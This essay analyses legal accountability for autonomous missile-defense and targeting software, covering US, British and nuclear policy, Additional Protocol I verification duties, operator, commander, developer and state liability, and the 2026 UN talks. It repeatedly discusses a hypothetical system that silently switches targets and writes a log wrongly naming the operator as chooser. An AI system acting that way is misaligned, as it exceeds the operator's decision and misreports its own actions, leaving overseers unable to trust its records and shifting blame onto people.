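The rules in the Senate bill are not law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, but on 14 July the full Senate failed to open debate on it. The House passed its own version eight days later. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a program for reporting AI incidents among the House bill's provisions. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text, and negotiators could easily drop the Senate's rules.

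### Targeting doctrine and British policy

US forces also follow targeting doctrine, meaning published guidance for staffs rather than the rules loaded into a system such as Aegis. Bloomberg reported on a revised version in June 2026. Joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. Because doctrine governs people rather than code, even a firm rule that a person must approve every target wouldn't stop an assignment program from replacing the target afterwards.

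Britain's standard is similar to the American one. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be supervision during an attack or setting the weapon's limits beforehand. A British system could therefore choose its own targets within limits that a person had set, and a rule allowing it to switch from target A to target B might count as one of those limits.

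In 2023, a House of Lords committee pressed the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt an official definition. It had some reason to be cautious, since a definition can become outdated or cover older defensive systems. But without one, Parliament can't easily tell whether a particular system breaches the policy.

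### Who decides on nuclear weapons

Nuclear commitments are firmer about the final decision than about the information behind it. The US defense policy act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. It also states that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities, which establishes whether an order is genuine. The act sets this out as policy and attaches no penalty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither side can verify that the other is complying.

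Neither commitment covers the warning data a president would see or the record of how he came to decide. Suppose software wrongly classifies a satellite launch as an attack, and an AI-written summary leaves out conflicting data from a radar station. If the president then orders a nuclear strike, he has made the decision himself, and his officers carry it out by hand. Both commitments are met, even though a machine's mistake largely determined the outcome. Petrov could doubt the warning in 1983 because he knew the system's weaknesses and saw that it was reporting only a few missiles, clues that a tidy summary might have removed.

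Earlier US policy addressed this problem. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2024, guidance issued with a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, prohibited agencies from removing that human. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, so the prohibition has apparently lapsed unless the classified annex or another document restores it. However, there is no public sign that anyone plans to take people out of nuclear warning.

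The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. If a president approved a strike on a missile silo and software then replaced the coordinates with those of a command bunker near a city, a person would still have made the decision to launch.

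## Who is responsible for a target the operator did not choose?

The state whose forces fired the weapon is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because nobody has to show which person or program picked the target. An operator who didn't know the AI had changed the target isn't guilty of a war crime, though a false log could make him look guilty. Commanders and developers may deserve more of the blame, but they are hard to hold criminally liable.

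Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" before the weapon fires to verify that the target is a military objective. The treaty's definition of an attack includes defensive violence against the enemy, so the duty applies to launching an interceptor. The United States never ratified the protocol. But Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, and the Pentagon's law of war manual lists similar precautions.

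### What an operator can verify before launch

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law;
- confirming that the object about to come under attack is the one that passed the other checks.

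He calls the last task "individuation". Rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but that doesn't establish that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry.

An operator can complete all four tasks before launch if he picks a specific target, but not if the weapon finds its own. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon then collects signals, compares them with the library and selects one radar. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, can leave more to the machine. It recognizes targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the features that matter legally. Rafael normally has the operator assign each bomb a target. The company says the user's own policy determines whether a bomb may attack something else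 when it can't find that target. Such a policy would be a re-selection rule that a person had knowingly adopted.

Attackers have a duty to try to verify their targets. Governments rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" they had the right target, and they still disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Under Britain's manual, attackers must presume a target is protected only if the doubt is "substantial", while Norway's requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a belief held in good faith. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

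The duty also continues until the attack. Norway's manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify him again, even if he is on an approved target list.

### When the weapon attacks something else

Suppose the operator has completed all four tasks for missile A, and the software then sends the interceptor to missile B. His verification doesn't cover B, because the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack. If the software compares B with a stored profile of a ballistic missile, it repeats part of the verification, much as a Harpy would. If it carries over the approval for A, nobody has verified B. If two tracks have swapped numbers, the earlier checks are attributed to the wrong missile.

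Changing the target can undo other legal judgments as well. An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and Sari argues that nobody can weigh the two before knowing the actual target. The operator may have judged that debris from A would fall into the sea, but the software may then switch to B, whose debris will land on a crowded street. The software could return the decision to him, make the judgment itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Returning the decision takes time, and Sari notes wide agreement that current AI can't make such judgments. Breaking off is technically simpler, but an interceptor that did so whenever debris might hit a building would be useless over a city.

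Sari disagrees with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, about how much of the legal assessment a machine may do. The ICRC says people must make every legal determination themselves. On its view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, and that person must be satisfied then that every strike it could make would be lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari replies that nobody can confirm the identity of a target the weapon has yet to find. He adds that if people had to make every determination in advance, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

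Sari is right that the machine does some of the verifying, but the ICRC's position may be less self-defeating than he suggests. If a weapon can operate only for ten minutes over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, a person could reasonably conclude beforehand that anything it might attack would be a lawful target. Neither view permits silent substitution. An operator who thinks his interceptor can attack only A hasn't judged whether an attack on B would be lawful. Nor does he meet Sari's condition for delegating a verification task, which is that the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards.

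Even so, destroying B would probably not be a war crime, because an incoming enemy missile is a lawful target and it was the enemy who killed the people in the town. The protocol requires a defender to protect its own civilians "to the maximum extent feasible", but leaves commanders wide discretion over where to use their last interceptor. An inquiry would mostly be about negligence and military discipline. Criminal law matters much more if the software moves the interceptor from missile A to an airliner, C.

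### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The attacker has to mean to attack them and know the facts that make them civilians. An operator who ordered an attack on missile A met neither condition when the interceptor hit airliner C. The United States and Russia don't belong to the ICC, and national laws vary.

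A log that read "operator selected C" would be evidence that the operator meant to attack C, but weaker evidence of what he believed C was. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes decided to fire on the aircraft his missiles hit, but he thought it was a fighter. To convict the operator, a prosecutor would also need something like a screen recording that showed C labelled as a civilian aircraft. Radar data or code that revealed the switch might create enough doubt to acquit him.

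The operator is at greater risk of punishment in proceedings that require less proof than a criminal trial. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. When they entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an empty field, and the crew settled on the hospital because it roughly matched a description of the building. US Central Command's 2016 investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but did not call this a war crime because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative discipline, and none faced a criminal trial. An operator could lose his career in a similar administrative process because of a log entry that would not be enough to convict him in court.

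### The commander

A commander may be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. The Rome Statute requires that he knew, or should have known, that forces under his effective control were committing crimes or about to commit them, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit crimes, and an operator who ordered an attack on a missile hasn't committed one.

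Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision to use the system. The ICC would normally require that he intended an attack on civilians or knew that one would follow in the ordinary course of events, and its judges have read that knowledge standard as requiring virtual certainty. Suppose a fault sends the interceptor to a civilian aircraft in one of every 200 launches. An attack on civilians is unlikely in any single launch, but the chance of at least one over 1,000 launches is 99.3 percent (1 − 0.995^1000). It is unclear whether a court would treat that as knowledge.

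Other courts have used a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that test, a commander who knew about the fault and accepted the risk could be guilty.

A log that wrongly identifies the operator as the person who chose the target could hurt or help the commander. If investigators believe it, they have the subordinate's crime that the case against him lacked, and they may ask why he didn't prevent or punish it. But he can answer that every earlier incident was attributed to an operator, so he had no reason to suspect the software. He might sincerely have responded to each incident by ordering more training. A commander who had read engineers' warnings about the fault couldn't use that defense, so those warnings are more important evidence than the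 log.

### The developer

Programmers are the hardest to prosecute for a war crime. The Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime, but generally only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A programmer who leaves the operator's choice of target out of the calculation that assigns weapons to targets has no such purpose, and may have written the code years before the war. National laws on negligent killing might apply, but a prosecutor would have to trace a death to one person's carelessness in a product that hundreds of people built and tested.

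Civil claims don't require criminal intent, but in the United States they face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and several companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court threw out the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the law barred combat-related claims against the government and that the companies were protected for similar reasons.

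If the log records the operator as having chosen the target, the manufacturer's natural defense is user error. To rebut this, the operator or the victims' families would need the source code, test reports and design documents, most of which the manufacturer or the military holds. If the developer deliberately programmed the log to name the operator, the government that bought the system might have a fraud case, but proving intent would depend on the same documents.

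### The state

A state can be responsible for a strike whether or not any individual is to blame. Under the articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The articles do not generally require intent, and it makes no difference whether the operator or his software picked the airliner.

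A destroyed airliner doesn't by itself prove that the state breached its duty to verify the target. If the cause was a fault that no reasonable test would have found, the state may have done everything feasible. The victims' families would have a stronger case if engineers had reported the fault or if nobody had tested the system with two targets. They could also rely on treaties that protect civil aircraft.

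A false record may therefore help the state, even though it can't shift responsibility to the software. The government could present the attack as one person's isolated mistake, when the real failure was the decision to field software that changes targets without notice. The other side would have trouble disproving this because it doesn't have the logs. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent had exclusive control of the territory where the events happened. A court might extend that reasoning to a state with exclusive control of a weapon's records.

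The Vincennes case shows that a state can pay without anyone being found guilty. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, and no court convicted a member of the crew.

### Is there really nobody to blame?

Philosophers have argued since at least 2004 that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" that year in *The Responsibility Gap*. He started from the idea that people are responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could foresee, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unjust.

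Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths. In his view, programmers aren't responsible for choices they couldn't predict, especially if they warned the buyer that the weapon could be unpredictable, and a commander isn't responsible for an attack that his orders didn't determine. He also argued that punishing a machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

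This argument doesn't fit an ordinary assignment program well. If the program drops the operator's designation whenever it can't satisfy every constraint, it does so because a programmer wrote that rule and the military accepted the product. The argument fits much better when a learned classifier mistakes airliner C for a missile because of an odd radar echo that no reasonable test would have included.

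*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish studied, including the 1979 failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the people nearest the system took much of the blame, although they had only limited control over what it did. This protected the technology's reputation. In the false log example, software would assign the blame to the operator before any lawyer or press officer became involved.

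A gap is evidential if a complete and accurate record of everything people and machines did would show that someone was at fault. The mislabelled target field is an example, since someone designed it and someone approved the software. A gap is true if the full record would show only people who had tested carefully and acted reasonably. Better logs can close only evidential gaps. There is also a middle case, in which a programmer is to blame for carelessness that the record clearly shows, but no court will convict him because no criminal law covers it.

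Sparrow's critics often place responsibility with the people who put the weapon into use. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers and the military and civilian leaders who control how such weapons operate share responsibility for what they do. A general who fields a system knowing that it can switch targets has risked other people's lives, and it is fair to hold him responsible for that risk. But this doesn't make him responsible for choosing to attack an airliner. Sharing responsibility among dozens of people also lets each of them blame the others.

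Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which a commander would sign before a battle after taking time to consider what a weapon may do. They are modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they later can't decide for themselves. As with an operator's signed advance order, an inquiry could check a change of target against the directive. The medical comparison also suggests a weakness, since commanders can't foresee every attack any more than patients can foresee every illness, and a directive broad enough to cover all cases would be little more than permission for the machine to decide.

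### What people are supposed to do

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give one of the clearer accounts of meaningful human control, which reserves three roles for people.

- As a fail-safe, a person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm.
- As a bearer of accountability, a person can answer legally if the weapon breaks the law.
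- As a moral agent, a person makes the decisions that affect human life, so that no machine makes them.

An operator who has a working stop button but isn't told that the target changed can't act as a fail-safe. He isn't acting as the moral agent either, since a formula decided to give up the town. But a false log would still make him seem accountable, because it attributes the attack to him. A military that judged human control only by whether it had someone to hold accountable would conclude that the system was working.

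Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set different conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The "tracing" condition requires that what happened be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. In the hospital example, the assignment program fails to track the operator's reason for defending A. Tracing might still lead to the engineer who wrote the switching rule, but investigators who relied on a false log would be led to the wrong person.

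These conditions don't require a person to approve every target, which is an advantage in missile defense. They are also harder to test. An inspector can check whether a launcher waits for approval, but people can easily disagree about whether a system "responds to the relevant human reasons."

### The UN text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted a report, according to a United Nations transcript. The non-binding report sets out elements of a possible agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

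According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. But the organization says Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening it. The final text leaves out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. It also drops the June draft's requirement that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

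According to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day of the talks revising the text behind closed doors. They reportedly removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and the US and Russian governments didn't respond to its questions.

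Traceability was a more useful safeguard for a wrongly blamed operator than human review, because it would have given states a reason to ask whether a weapon's records show who or what chose the target.

The June draft's definition of an autonomous weapon excluded weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target. A log that names the operator would make a weapon that picked its own target wrongly appear to fall outside the definition.

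Governments also disagree about what the remaining words require. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't call for constant direct control of a weapon. This reading is defensible for missile defense, where constant direct control is often impossible. Under it, a state could also accept the text without changing any of its weapons.

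### The November conference

Support for negotiations was broad before the CCW's Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at the conference.

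*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference weakened the proposed mandate. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, but he gives a detailed sequence of events, and the outcome he describes matches other reports.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
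2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

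States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw two more years of delay. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument but any single party can still prevent it from becoming law.

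Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold says Washington and Moscow both got what they wanted. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays reporting by The Guardian and cites diplomats who said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. But the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* mentions a US proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent.

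The other positions don't follow the usual alliances. More than 100 states asked for new law, according to Antena 3, and China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. Some states argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Their argument holds for an attack on an airliner, because existing law already requires verification and makes the state answer for its forces. But no specific rule in it requires a weapon's log to separate the machine's choices from the operator's.

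The ICRC's proposals wouldn't by themselves require traceability. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. An incoming missile is military by nature, so an interceptor could meet both conditions and still switch from target A to target B without notifying the operator. Unless the experts restore traceability during the next two years, a treaty based on their September text could still allow the false log.

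States that don't want to wait could negotiate outside the CCW, where they wouldn't need Russia's consent. States did this for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States never joined that ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.
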